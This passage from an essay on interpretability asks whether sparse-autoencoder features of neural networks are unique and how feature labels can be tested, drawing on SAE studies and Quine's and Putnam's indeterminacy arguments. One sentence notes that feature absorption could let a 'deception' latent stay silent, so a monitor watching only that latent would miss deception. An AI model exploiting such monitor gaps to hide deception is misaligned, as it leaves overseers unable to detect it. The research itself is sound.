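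Each latent in an SAE has an encoder direction, which determines when it fires, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose paired the latents of the two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a latent as shared if both of its directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the corresponding directions of the same counterpart (identical directions score 1 and perpendicular ones 0). Only 42% of the latents were shared, and only 30% were for SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B. The share of latents without a counterpart fell slowly as more SAEs were trained on Pythia. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in any one still had no counterpart in the other eight.

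The latents without counterparts were harder to label on average, but some had good labels. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its similarity to its assigned partner in the other SAE was just 0.10. A researcher who had trained only the second SAE might never have considered that the model represents such a feature.

These percentages depend on the method. Paulo and Belrose found that longer training increased the overlap and that larger dictionaries reduced it. Overlap was higher for SAEs with a penalty on activity than for those with a fixed number of active latents, and earlier studies of GPT-2 had found over 90% agreement with smaller dictionaries. Still, a method that produces the same features every time may just have a strong bias, so we can't assume the most consistent SAE is closest to the network's own features.

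The SAEs may disagree because they need more data. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on different amounts of activation data and compared them with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on the model Gemma-2-2B, the share of closely matching latents rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. Even with these smaller amounts of data, the SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as the one trained on 500 million tokens. Two SAEs can therefore reconstruct a layer about equally well with mostly different latents.

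Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, dictionaries trained on more and more data will come to match. But one of these assumptions is that all the best solutions to the training problem use the same directions, which is what we want to find out.

They also describe a finding by Gerasimov and colleagues that makes the disagreement less alarming. The latents that change with the seed contribute little to reconstruction, and they group into small subspaces that do recur across seeds. Two surveyors might choose different axes for the same field and agree on where every tree stands, but give each tree different coordinates. If SAEs differ only in this way, the network has stable subspaces, but we have not yet found a reason in the activations to prefer one set of axes.

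### The latent that misses "short"

Changing the size of the dictionary can also change which latents appear. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, that split into three in a larger SAE, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded text. This is called feature splitting, and it need not be a problem. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found separate latents for tokens that start with "L" and "l", and anyone who wants a single latent for both can easily combine them.

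Chanin and colleagues also identified a more troublesome kind of splitting, which they call *absorption*. Suppose the model has one direction for words that start with S and another for whatever else is distinctive about the word "short". Whenever the second is present, so is the first. The SAE can therefore add the "starts with S" direction to the decoder direction of its "short" latent and leave the general latent off:

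| Word | No absorption: "S" latent | No absorption: "short" latent | Absorption: "S" latent | Absorption: "short" latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| snake | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| short | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Both arrangements reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the one with absorption needs only one active latent for "short". Let $p$ be the probability of "short", $q$ the probability of any other word that starts with S, and $\delta$ the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. Chanin and colleagues show that the expected activity of the two latents is

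$$p(2-\delta) + q,$$

which falls as $\delta$ rises. Their proof lets the decoder direction for "short" grow longer as it absorbs the other one. Many SAEs fix the length of every decoder direction at 1, but absorption still pays in that case, since the activity for "short" falls from 2 to about 1.41.

Something very like this happens in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B. Latent 6510 seems to detect words that start with S, but on "short" it doesn't fire, and latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead. Latent 1085's decoder direction is only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as latent 6510's is, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount to that direction. When Chanin and colleagues set latent 1085 to zero, the model became much worse at naming the first letter of "short". The effect disappeared when they removed the "starts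 with S" part of the latent's direction before setting it to zero.

In the table, the general latent's activity perfectly fits the content "starts with S, except *short*". Not firing on "short" is correct if the latent represents that, but a miss if it represents "starts with S". This is the disjunction problem in reverse, since the rival content is narrower than the label.

The choice of vehicle matters here. The activations for "short" still include the full "starts with S" direction, so their score along it is 1, just as it is for "snake". The exception comes from the SAE's encoder, not from the network, so we have no reason to include it in the content if the vehicle is the direction. Content that includes the exception fits better if the vehicle is the latent's activity, but the SAE calculates that number and the network may never use it.

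Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Absorption could matter for safety because a "deception" latent might fail to activate on a forged invoice if a more specific latent for forged invoices had absorbed the deception feature. A developer who monitored only the general latent would then miss the deception.

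### Is "Einstein" one feature or several?

Leask and colleagues call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that its units don't break down into smaller ones. They tested for completeness by moving latents between eight SAEs of different sizes, trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small. A latent from a larger SAE contained information that a smaller one lacked if adding it improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction, and repeated information the smaller SAE already had if it made the reconstruction worse.

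Many latents in the larger sparse autoencoders (SAEs) captured information that the smaller SAEs had missed, so the smaller SAEs were incomplete. Many others repeated information that the smaller SAEs already had. Some of these repeated latents were similar to several latents in the smaller SAE, as "blue square" is to "blue" and "square", so the larger SAEs were adding combinations as well as new information.

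To break such combinations down, Leask and colleagues trained a "meta-SAE" on the decoder directions of another SAE. It rewrote a latent for "Einstein" as a sum of parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". This is good evidence that the "Einstein" direction overlaps with more general ones, but weaker evidence that the network builds Einstein from them, because a meta-SAE is also trained to find sparse sums and so has the same bias as the SAE it analyses. These three labels also don't add up to "Einstein". Max Planck was a famous German scientist too, and a latent that fired as readily on Planck as on Einstein would be mislabelled "Einstein". Either the remaining parts distinguish Einstein from Planck, or the whole direction has content that the labels of its parts don't capture when combined.

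### A case for one correct division

The most developed argument for a single division comes from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. Suppose that every activation is a sum of at most $K$ directions from a dictionary of $M$, and that the directions are distinct enough for us to recover which ones are present. Suppose also that the inputs include every combination of $K$ directions, in sufficiently varied strengths. Peng and colleagues prove that any equally well-behaved dictionary that describes the activations exactly must then satisfy three conditions:

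- It can't use fewer than $K$ directions per input.
- If it also has $M$ directions and uses at most $K$ of them per input, it is the same dictionary in a different order.
- If it has fewer than $M$ directions, it must sometimes use at least $2K$ of them.

This is a strong result, but it requires every combination to occur, which is demanding. In the example of colours and shapes, no input is both a circle and a square, so the theorem doesn't apply, and the nine-latent dictionary can use fewer latents per input than the six-latent one. The requirement also fails for the word "short", which never occurs without its first letter.

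Peng and colleagues separately prove that, for such hierarchies, a large enough SAE should have latents for both the general case and the specific ones. Their theorem assumes that the specific feature is sometimes stronger than the general one. Absorption would then require the general latent to have negative activity, which SAEs don't allow. Chanin and colleagues' proof instead assumes that both features have a fixed strength of 1. In a simulation where the general feature's strength varied a little, they found partial absorption, with the general latent firing weakly on the specific case. Whether larger SAEs will get rid of absorption therefore depends on how feature strengths vary in real models.

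Peng and colleagues tested their theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single list of numbers. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents. About 70% of the decoder directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE. Some general latents also disappeared at medium sizes and then came back, as the theory predicts. The table shows how often the latent closest to "starts with *a*" fired on inputs with four different beginnings:

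| Latents in the SAE | ah- | ab- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the SAE with 2,048 latents, more specific latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" had largely replaced a more general one. This dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs use as many active latents at once as the largest. They suggest that splitting may result mainly from too strict a limit on how many latents can be active at once.

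Larger SAEs also separated some puzzling mixtures. In an SAE with 4,096 latents, one latent fired on the word "transform", on electrical transformers and on a question about Autobots, the robots from the *Transformers* films. The largest SAE had a separate latent for each. So at least some polysemantic latents seem to be mixtures that a better tool can separate.

Despite the apparent conflict, these results could be compatible with those of Paulo and Belrose, who found less agreement in larger dictionaries. 70% of 4,096 latents is about 2,900, or roughly 2% of the largest dictionary. These latents could persist while many of the others still depend on the seed. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, the persistent latents tended to be those that fired most often. Embedding models may also be easier to divide into features than the internal layers of language models, where the other groups found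 disagreement.

### Testing whether a latent is real

If SAEs disagree, a test could help separate real latents from accidents of training. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, borrows one from statistics. The method creates a copy of each latent, called a knockoff, which has the same correlations with the other latents but no connection of its own with the labels in a task. A simple classifier then predicts the labels from the latents and their copies. A latent passes if the classifier relies on it sufficiently more than on its copy.

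Enkhbayar applied this to the 512 most active latents in an SAE for Pythia-70M, using film reviews labelled as positive or negative. 129 latents passed at a threshold that should keep false discoveries to about 10% on average. Enkhbayar concludes that about three quarters of the latents are noise or spurious correlations, but that doesn't follow, because the test only measures whether a latent helps to predict sentiment. A latent that tracked place names perfectly should fail it. The test also doesn't show whether the network uses the latents that pass.

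We also can't rely on whether a latent is easy to label. In several of Ghosh and colleagues' comparisons, SAEs trained on less data had better label scores, although few of their latents were reproducible. A good label may also reflect patterns in the text more than anything about the network. Even a language model with random weights has related activations for repeated words, so an SAE trained on those activations could have a latent for a particular word although the model has learned nothing. An untrained network of the same design is therefore a useful control. If its latents are as easy to label as the trained network's, the labels alone aren't evidence that training produced those features.

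### One division, several or none?

If there is one correct division and current tools miss it, SAEs with different seeds, sizes and training data should agree more as training methods improve. Peng and colleagues found some agreement. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation. Longon and colleagues found that the deep layers of image classifiers trained from different seeds matched better when compared by SAE latents than by neurons.

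But SAEs could agree because they are all trained to represent activations as sparse sums. Every Mercator map makes Greenland look about as big as Africa, and checking more of them wouldn't correct the mistake. Finding the same directions with a method that doesn't reward sparsity, such as one based on how later layers use the activations, would be much better evidence.

Several divisions might instead be correct for different purposes. Paulo and Belrose lean towards this view, as do Leask and colleagues, who recommend trying SAEs of several sizes to see which suits the task. Nine latents may be convenient for checking how a network treats each kind of coloured shape. But separate "blue" and "triangle" latents are more useful than a list with no "blue triangle" for predicting how the network will respond to blue triangles when the SAE's training data had none.

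This view would gain support if one later neuron responded to blue in any shape while another responded only to blue squares, because the network would then be using both divisions. The view doesn't imply that all divisions are equally good. If two random seeds give different axes for the same subspace, and neither set has a special role in later layers, we have no reason to call either one a correct division into features.

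The remaining possibility is that some or all of what a network represents isn't divided into separate units. Weekdays can be arranged in a circle, but they are still seven separate things, whereas hues shade into one another. An SAE with six latents for hue would cut the colour circle into six arcs, and one with twelve would cut it into twelve, although the network itself might have no boundaries between hues. In that case, we would expect the SAE's boundaries to change with the random seed, the arcs to keep narrowing as the dictionary grew, and the network's output to change smoothly as we moved its activations from one arc to the next.

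But a curved arrangement isn't enough to show this. Peng and colleagues point out that a few discrete features can trace a curve if their strengths vary together, and they found small sets of latents that do so for dates and colours.

The answer may also differ between parts of a network. "Starts with *a*" seems to be a good candidate for a discrete feature, because it came back when the SAE had enough latents. Hue may have no discrete features, in which case the SAE would set the range of hues covered by a latent called "orange". We could still ask whether the network had represented a particular hue correctly, but not whether it had correctly placed that hue within the latent's range.

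## Could every feature be reinterpreted at once without changing anything observable?

Suppose researchers agreed on how to divide a network into features and labeled each one. Someone could still object that a completely different set of labels would fit just as well. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine raised this objection about words, arguing that even all the facts about how people use a language would not determine what its terms refer to. He called this the inscrutability of reference, but later said "indeterminacy" would have been a better word because he thought there was no right answer to find.

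### Rabbits and rabbit parts

Quine imagined a translator among people whose language no outsider knows. A rabbit runs past, and one of them says "Gavagai". The translator writes down "rabbit" and tests this guess by asking "Gavagai?" on other occasions. The speaker says yes when there is a rabbit and no when there is only an owl. But a second translator could write down "undetached rabbit part" and get exactly the same answers, because wherever there is a rabbit there is also an undetached part of one, such as an ear (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*). A third could write down "rabbit stage", meaning a rabbit at a single moment.

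Quine thought that only facts about what speakers are disposed to say in which circumstances could settle the translation. Since those facts fit all three translations, he concluded that none is the correct one. Someone who thinks that other facts matter, such as the history of the word, can accept the example and reject the conclusion.

### Shifting every name

Quine later relied on a more general argument, which Nimtz (2005) describes in two steps in *Reassessing Referential Indeterminacy*. First, we give every object a proxy that no other object shares. Then we reinterpret the whole language so that each name refers to the proxy of its old referent, and each predicate applies to the proxies of the things it used to apply to.

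Suppose there are only three objects: a cat called Felix, a dog called Rover and a rabbit called Flopsy. The dog chases the cat, and the cat chases the rabbit. Let the cat's proxy be the dog, the dog's proxy the rabbit, and the rabbit's proxy the cat.

| Expression | Usual interpretation | Shifted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Felix" | the cat | the dog |
| "Rover" | the dog | the rabbit |
| "Flopsy" | the rabbit | the cat |
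| "is a cat" | the cat | the dog |
| "chases" | dog to cat, cat to rabbit | rabbit to dog, dog to cat |

We can now check some sentences:

| Sentence | Usual interpretation | Shifted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Felix is a cat" | true | true: "is a cat" applies to the dog |
| "Rover is a cat" | false | false: it doesn't apply to the rabbit |
| "Rover chases Felix" | true | true: "chases" links rabbit to dog |
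| "Felix chases Flopsy" | true | true: it links dog to cat |
| "Flopsy chases Felix" | false | false: it doesn't link cat to dog |

The same thing happens with any sentence, because the names and predicates move together. If $f(a)$ is the proxy of $a$, and $f(P)$ contains the proxies of everything in $P$, then

$$a \in P \iff f(a) \in f(P).$$

Sentences about numbers, such as "exactly two animals chase something", also keep their truth values, since different animals always have different proxies.

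The new interpretation has to match the old one's truth values as circumstances change. If "Felix is asleep" is true now and false in an hour, it must be so under both interpretations. Hilary Putnam ensured this by applying the shift in every possible situation. "Is asleep" then applies to the dog in exactly the situations where the cat is asleep, whatever the dog is doing, so "Felix is asleep" is true in the same situations as before. One of Putnam's own shifts swaps cats with cherries, assuming there are equally many of each. This *permutation argument* is more radical than the "gavagai" example because the new referents need not be related to the old ones.

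### From names to features

Suppose a language model has a feature for each of the three animals and one for chasing. Someone asks it who chases Felix, the Rover feature becomes active, and the model answers "Rover". We can shift the contents of all four features as the table shows. This changes only what the features represent. The activations, the output words and the effects of any intervention, which are what researchers record, all stay the same.

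An example from the philosopher Donald Davidson applies particularly well to features for places. Suppose "Rome" refers to the area 100 miles south of Rome, and every other place name shifts south by the same distance. If a linear probe can read a city's latitude from a model's activations, another probe can read the shifted place's latitude equally well by subtracting about 1.4 degrees. Davidson thought choosing between such interpretations was as harmless as choosing between Fahrenheit and Celsius, provided we stick to one.

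For image models, swapping only the labels "cat" and "dog" is not enough. All the cat feature's firings on cats would become mistakes, and we could no longer explain how the network names animals correctly. We also have to change which thing the feature describes. We can pair every cat with a dog and let everything else be its own partner. The cat feature could then represent that *the partner of* the thing in the picture is a dog. That is accurate for a photograph of a cat and inaccurate for a photograph of a dog or a fox, just as the content "cat" would be, so the reinterpretation doesn't even change which firings are mistakes.

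Rotating a network's activation space does almost the opposite of this shift, though the two are easy to confuse. If a cat produces activations of (3, 4), they score 5 along the direction (0.6, 0.8). Rotating the space by 90 degrees changes the activations to (−4, 3) and the direction to (−0.8, 0.6), and the score is still 3.2 + 1.8 = 5. If we also rotate the weights that read this layer, the output doesn't change.

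| | Shifting the contents | Rotating the space |
|---|---|---|
| Activations and directions | same | different |
| Outputs | same | same |
| What the features represent | different | same |

The toy models mentioned earlier also looked less alike than they were because their vehicles differed. Suppose one network has a neuron for cats alone, while another has a neuron that mixes cats, cars and clocks equally. Under Longon and colleagues' assumptions, the two neurons correlate at only $1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.58, even if both networks store the same properties. If the contents shifted instead, the neurons would match perfectly but represent different things.

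### Can we reinterpret "cause" too?

The obvious reply to the permutation argument is that cats make the cat feature fire, while the objects the permutation pairs them with don't. A cat may be paired with a dog asleep in another city. If we remove the cat from the picture, the feature stops firing, but nothing we do to the dog affects the feature.

Putnam answered that "cause" is just another word we can reinterpret. If we add to our theory that a feature represents whatever causes it to fire, we can reinterpret "causes" along with everything else, so that "Felix causes the feature to fire" stays true when "Felix" refers to the dog. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Putnam thought any further constraint would fail in the same way, since it would only add more words to interpret.

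This seems to mistake what a causal theory claims, which is that the causal relation itself settles the content, not our description of it. A lock opens only for a key of the right shape, and reinterpreting the word "shape" doesn't change which keys fit. If Putnam is right that our word "cause" is indeterminate, then so is our word "cat", and the problem is no longer specific to networks. When we label a feature "cat", we translate it into our language. If the meanings of all our words change together, the label's meaning changes with them, and "cat" is still a better label than "dog".

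Causes and locations rule out a good deal, but not everything. Nimtz shows this using only facts about behaviour that Quine and Davidson themselves accept. The word "tiger", used as a warning, is tied to situations with a tiger in them, and to a particular place in those situations. That is enough to exclude most of the proxies that philosophers have suggested:

| Proxy for a tiger | What counts against it |
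|---|---|
| the rest of the universe | never in the same situation as the tiger |
| the tiger's shadow | in the situation, but not in the same place |
| one tiger's whisker, another tiger's nose | not all things of one kind |
| the tiger's centre of gravity | can't cause anything |
| the tiger's surface | nothing, unless we distinguish causes very finely |

Nimtz concludes that, at worst, "tiger" refers to tigers or to their surfaces or textures, which is much less alarming than referring to cherries. In a network we may be able to narrow this down further. A feature that fires only on photographs of cats responds to light from the cat's surface, so "cat surface" is a serious candidate for what it represents. For a feature that also fires on X-rays of cats, "cat" is a better explanation of when it fires.

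### Are some contents more natural than others?

David Lewis thought that causes alone don't determine which interpretation is correct. Of all the interpretations that otherwise fit, he thought the correct one assigns the most *natural* properties. Green, for example, is more natural than Goodman's "grue" because all green things resemble one another in a way that grue things don't. Lewis took it to be a basic fact about the world that some properties are natural, whatever concepts people happen to prefer.

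Naturalness doesn't obviously count against the shifted content of a single feature in a permutation, since being a dog is as natural as being a cat. The shift looks strange only when we consider the other features. "Is asleep" now applies to a dog whenever a particular cat is asleep, and "chases" links animals that aren't chasing each other. So if Lewis is right, naturalness counts against the scheme as a whole, even though some of its contents are natural.

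A preference for natural contents might also favour "cat" over "cat or fox". But a network may have learned something unnatural, such as the faint pixel patterns that help classifiers recognise ordinary images. If we always prefer natural contents, we may call a feature "cat" even when its response to one of those patterns explains more of what it does. Naturalness seems more useful for choosing between contents that explain the network's behaviour equally well.

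### What would separate a rabbit from its parts?

Knowing what makes a feature fire does little to show whether it represents rabbits or undetached rabbit parts. If we cover a rabbit's ear, its face may still make the feature fire, but the face is also an undetached rabbit part.

One suggested test is to point to a rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and ask, "Is this gavagai the same as that gavagai?" If the speaker says yes, "gavagai" seems to mean "rabbit", since an ear and a foot are different parts. Quine replied that the expression we translate as "is the same as" might mean "is part of the same rabbit as".

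Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor tried to strengthen this kind of objection by considering how terms combine. Suppose a brown rabbit has one white foot. If "gavagai" applied to rabbit parts, speakers should accept "white gavagai" of what they see, because the foot is a white rabbit part. If they refuse, we could translate their word for "white" as "part of a white animal", but then we need to explain why they also use that word for snow. Mark Richard and Christopher Hookway think such adjustments are always possible, however odd they become.

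These arguments from how terms combine don't affect the permutation argument. Nimtz points out that shifting each object to a single proxy preserves identity, plurals and numbers, whereas replacing rabbits with rabbit parts disturbs all three because a rabbit has many parts. Causal links do count against cherries, though not against rabbit parts.

A network could do something similar to combining terms if it had a mechanism for counting. Imagine an image model that divides each picture into small patches and has a rabbit feature that can fire on any of them. A later component gives the number of rabbits:

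| Picture | Patches on which the rabbit feature fires | Count |
|---|---|---|
| One small rabbit | 3 | 1 |
| One large rabbit | 12 | 1 |
| Four small rabbits | 12 | 4 |
| One rabbit behind a post, visible on both sides | 6, in two groups | 1 |

The count follows the number of whole rabbits, not the amount of fur or the number of visible pieces. If researchers found states that group the patches by animal, and merging two of those states lowered the count by one, that would be strong evidence that the states represent rabbits. The feature that fires on each patch might still represent "rabbit part here", so Quine's first two translations could each be right about a different vehicle in the same network.

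The way a network tracks a rabbit could show whether it represents rabbits or rabbit stages. In a video, a rabbit in view for 100 frames has 100 stages if each stage lasts one frame. Suppose a network keeps a single state for the rabbit, updates the rabbit's position from frame to frame, and maintains the state while the rabbit passes behind a tree. Interpreting the state as "rabbit" explains this more simply than interpreting it as "rabbit stage", because the second interpretation also requires us to say that the network groups stages of the same rabbit. However, Lewis wrote in 1975 that we should be suspicious of any method said to settle objectively whether "gavagai" applies to lasting rabbits or to their stages.

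Many networks need neither ability. A network that only sorts single photographs into "rabbit" and "no rabbit" uses its rabbit feature in the same way whether the feature represents rabbits, rabbit parts or rabbit stages.

### Does shared structure fix reference?

In the three-animal example, the shift worked only because we changed the meaning of "chases" along with the names. If "chases" keeps its usual meaning, only one assignment of names to animals keeps all the sentences true. So if something fixed the relations between a network's features, the pattern of those relations might fix what the features represent. Similarity is the obvious relation to try, because similar inputs tend to produce nearby activations.

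Different networks seem to arrive at similar patterns. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) compared 78 vision models by looking at which images each model placed close together. These groupings were more alike among models that did well on a wide range of tasks than among weaker ones. They also compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the nearest pictures in the vision model and checked whether the captions of those pictures were also nearest to its caption in the language model. Better language models tended to match the vision models more closely.

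They suggest that networks converge partly because of a shared reality, and partly because models that have to do more tasks have fewer adequate ways to represent their data. But training may also be part of the cause. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) discusses the hypothesis that the usual training method favours simple structures. Networks could then converge because they share this bias.

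Some of the measured convergence is also an artefact. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two ways larger models can look more alike when they aren't. With many dimensions and few samples, some measures give even unrelated activations a high similarity score. Researchers also often report only the best match between any layer of one model and any layer of the other. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers to compare, while two 48-layer models have 2,304, so the deeper models' best score is likely to be higher by chance.

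To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that pictures no longer went with their own captions, and calculated what scores to expect by chance. If $s$ is the real score, $\tau$ is a threshold that unrelated activations would rarely exceed, and 1 is the highest possible score, the corrected score is

$$\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

A score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5, for example, becomes 0.2. They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between a language model's ability and its agreement with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on a common measure that compares the overall pattern of similarities, but stayed near 0.85 on the measure based on nearest neighbours. They conclude that models increasingly agree on which things are neighbours but not on how far apart things are. They see this as refining the original hypothesis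 rather than refuting it.

Agreement about neighbours constrains content less than agreement about distances. Suppose a model places dogs one unit from wolves and cats two units from lynxes, with the two pairs far apart. If we swap "dog" with "cat" and "wolf" with "lynx", each animal keeps its nearest neighbour and only the distances change. With thousands of inputs, the pattern of neighbours may be irregular enough to rule out most such swaps, but we would have to show this.

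### Translating between models without a dictionary

There is better evidence that structure alone can pick out a unique match, at least between text models. Two embedding models usually turn the same text into completely different lists of numbers. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained vec2vec to translate one model's embeddings into the other's without any examples of the same text embedded by both.

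Vec2vec was trained on a million embeddings from each model, with the two sets made from different texts. It learned to produce translations that a second network couldn't distinguish from the target model's real embeddings. It also had to preserve the relations between embeddings and roughly recover the original when it translated an embedding into the other model's space and back.

In tests with batches of 8,192 texts, the translated embedding was often closer to the correct target than to any other. This happened 99% of the time for translations from a model called Granite to one called GTR, compared with 0% for the untranslated Granite embeddings. From GTR to another model, GTE, the figure was 93% on questions and Wikipedia answers like the training texts, but 12% on patient records. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues chose the best of several attempts.

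If we randomly reassigned one model's embeddings to different texts, the relations between them would no longer match those in the other model, and vec2vec shows that these relations can be enough to find the right pairing. But vec2vec only pairs embeddings with other embeddings. Jha and colleagues could use the translations to infer what an unknown email was about only because they could also put their own texts into the second model and see which embeddings came out. Without that, they could have matched the two sets of embeddings but not told which ones went with emails about money. Even linking an embedding to a text doesn't settle whether the embedding represents the words or the things they are about.

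The permutation argument still holds for the same reason. If we shift the contents of both models' features in the same way, every similarity score and translation stays the same. Landau and Keren argue that evidence of alignment supports only the modest claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. They think that to say what those structures represent, we would have to identify the vehicles, trace their causal role in each model, and explain how they contribute to its successes and failures. That probably means looking at particular tasks, since a structure that two models share may help one name animals and the other write captions.

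## Can testing a feature on more inputs separate the candidates?

A label usually comes from a small sample of the inputs that make a feature fire, and several candidate contents can fit that sample equally well. For example, researchers may label a feature "cat" without ever having tested it on a fox. This problem is more common in practice than the possibility that "cat" refers to cherries. Further tests should rule out some of the candidates, but how many depends heavily on which inputs researchers choose.

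### One neuron, three collections of text

Labelling a neuron by its strongest activations can go badly wrong, as Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). They gave the language model BERT sentences from several collections and examined the ones that most activated particular neurons in its last layer. For neuron 221, the answer depended on the collection:

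| Collection | What the top sentences had in common |
|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | the meaning of a song |
| Passages from Wikipedia | an event on a particular date |
| Novels | somebody taking out an object |

A researcher with only one of these collections could have labelled the neuron confidently. With all three, we might try the label "song meanings, dated events or taking things out", but a control experiment gives us reason to doubt it. Bolukbasi and colleagues also looked at the top ten sentences for random directions in activation space. Two annotators both found a pattern for 82% of the random directions and 80% of the neurons, compared with 14% of randomly chosen sets of sentences. We have no reason to think that BERT uses a random direction for anything, so a shared theme among a neuron's top sentences is weak evidence that the neuron represents that theme.

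The likely explanation is that each collection occupies its own region of activation space, within which similar sentences lie close together. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be neighbours, and so to share a topic. Similarly, the ten most northerly houses in a city may all be in one suburb and have the same kind of roof, although roofs have nothing to do with latitude. The annotators may also have imagined some of the patterns, since they often disagreed.

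Bolukbasi and colleagues did find some directions that meant the same thing in all four collections they used. Within a single collection, 23 to 30% of the neuron-word pairs they checked had a steady trend, with the word becoming more or less common as the neuron's activation rose. Only 1.9% had a steady trend in all four. That is still far more than we would expect by chance, but it suggests that testing on a single collection greatly exaggerates how much a neuron's label will generalise.

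### Labels written by a language model

People can't label millions of latents by hand, so they often use a language model. In 2023 Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to label about 300,000 neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 was given passages with a neuron's activations marked and wrote a description. It then predicted the activations from the description alone. The correlation between the predicted and real activations is called the simulation score.

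*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, by Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), describes a cheaper procedure for labelling SAE latents. They recorded activations over 10 million tokens of text and gave another language model 40 short passages for each latent. Labelling a million latents this way would cost about $200. The choice of passages affected how broad the labels were. Given only the passages with the strongest activations, the labelling model often wrote a precise label that left out much of what else activated the latent. Given passages from every level of activation, it could write a label too broad to be useful. The same latent might therefore be labelled "Siamese cat" from the first set of passages and "animal" from the second.

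### Two scores with opposite biases

As we saw earlier, precision (how often a label applies when the feature fires) favours disjunctive labels, while recall (how often the feature fires when the label applies) favours narrow ones. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate the difference with a neuron that fires on pets. The test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the neuron fires on the dogs and the cat. We can add "cat or dog" to the labels they compare:

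| Label | Precision | Recall | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cat or dog | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Adding "or bear" to "cat or dog" wouldn't lower its precision, and "dog" gets full marks for recall although the neuron also fires on a cat. (Some researchers, including Oikarinen and colleagues, use the two names the other way round, because they treat the label as a prediction of the neuron's activity.)

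As a compromise, the last column divides the number of images on which the neuron fires *and* the label applies by the number on which at least one of these is true. Oikarinen and colleagues tested whether 18 scores fell when a correct label was made much too narrow or much too broad. Only five passed both tests, including this one and Pearson's correlation. Perhaps the most common check, showing people the images that activate the neuron most strongly and asking whether the label fits, fails because it measures only precision.

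No score can separate "pet" from "cat or dog" on these six images. We would need a different image, such as one of a pet hamster.

A balanced score can also make the wrong choice about disjunctions. In the earlier example with 1,000 cats and 500 foxes, the cat feature fired on 900 of the cats and 100 of the foxes. Here is what happens to the overlap if it fires on more of the foxes:

| Foxes that make the feature fire | Overlap for "cat" | Overlap for "cat or fox" |
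|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| 250 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| 400 | 0.64 | 0.87 |

The better label changes from "cat" to "cat or fox" when the feature fires on about 43% of the foxes. The overlap score is a sensible way to summarise what the feature responds to. But a network that is bad at recognising foxes might have a feature that represents cats and fires on most foxes by mistake. The overlap score would then select "cat or fox" and count the mistakes as correct.

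### Do labels with high scores hold up?

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) audited 300 of GPT-4's labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They chose these at random from labels with simulation scores of at least 0.8, which only about 0.6% of the neurons had. They tested each neuron on new sentences containing words that fitted its label, and searched a large body of text for other words that made it fire.

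Neurons fired 64% of the time when their labels applied, but the labels applied only 50% of the time when the neurons fired. One neuron labelled "days of the week" fired in a sentence about Wednesday but not in one about Thursday. GPT-4's labels did much better than labels assigned to neurons at random. However, within this group, neurons with higher simulation scores didn't have more accurate labels.

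A label can get a high simulation score and still be badly wrong because the score came from only ten passages, five with strong activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the label "2000 and 2001". The mistake will show up only if one of the random passages contains "2001". If 0.1% of passages do, the probability of this is

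$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^5 \approx 0.005,$$

so about 199 times out of 200 the test will miss the mistake.

Newer scoring methods give more weight to passages on which a feature doesn't fire. In Paulo and colleagues' "detection" test, a language model uses the label to separate passages that activate the feature from passages that don't. Their "fuzzing" test is similar but uses individual words. *FADE* (2025) combines four scores, one of which measures whether text written to fit the label activates the feature more than random text does. *FADE* found that methods relying on a single score often gave incomplete or misleading labels.

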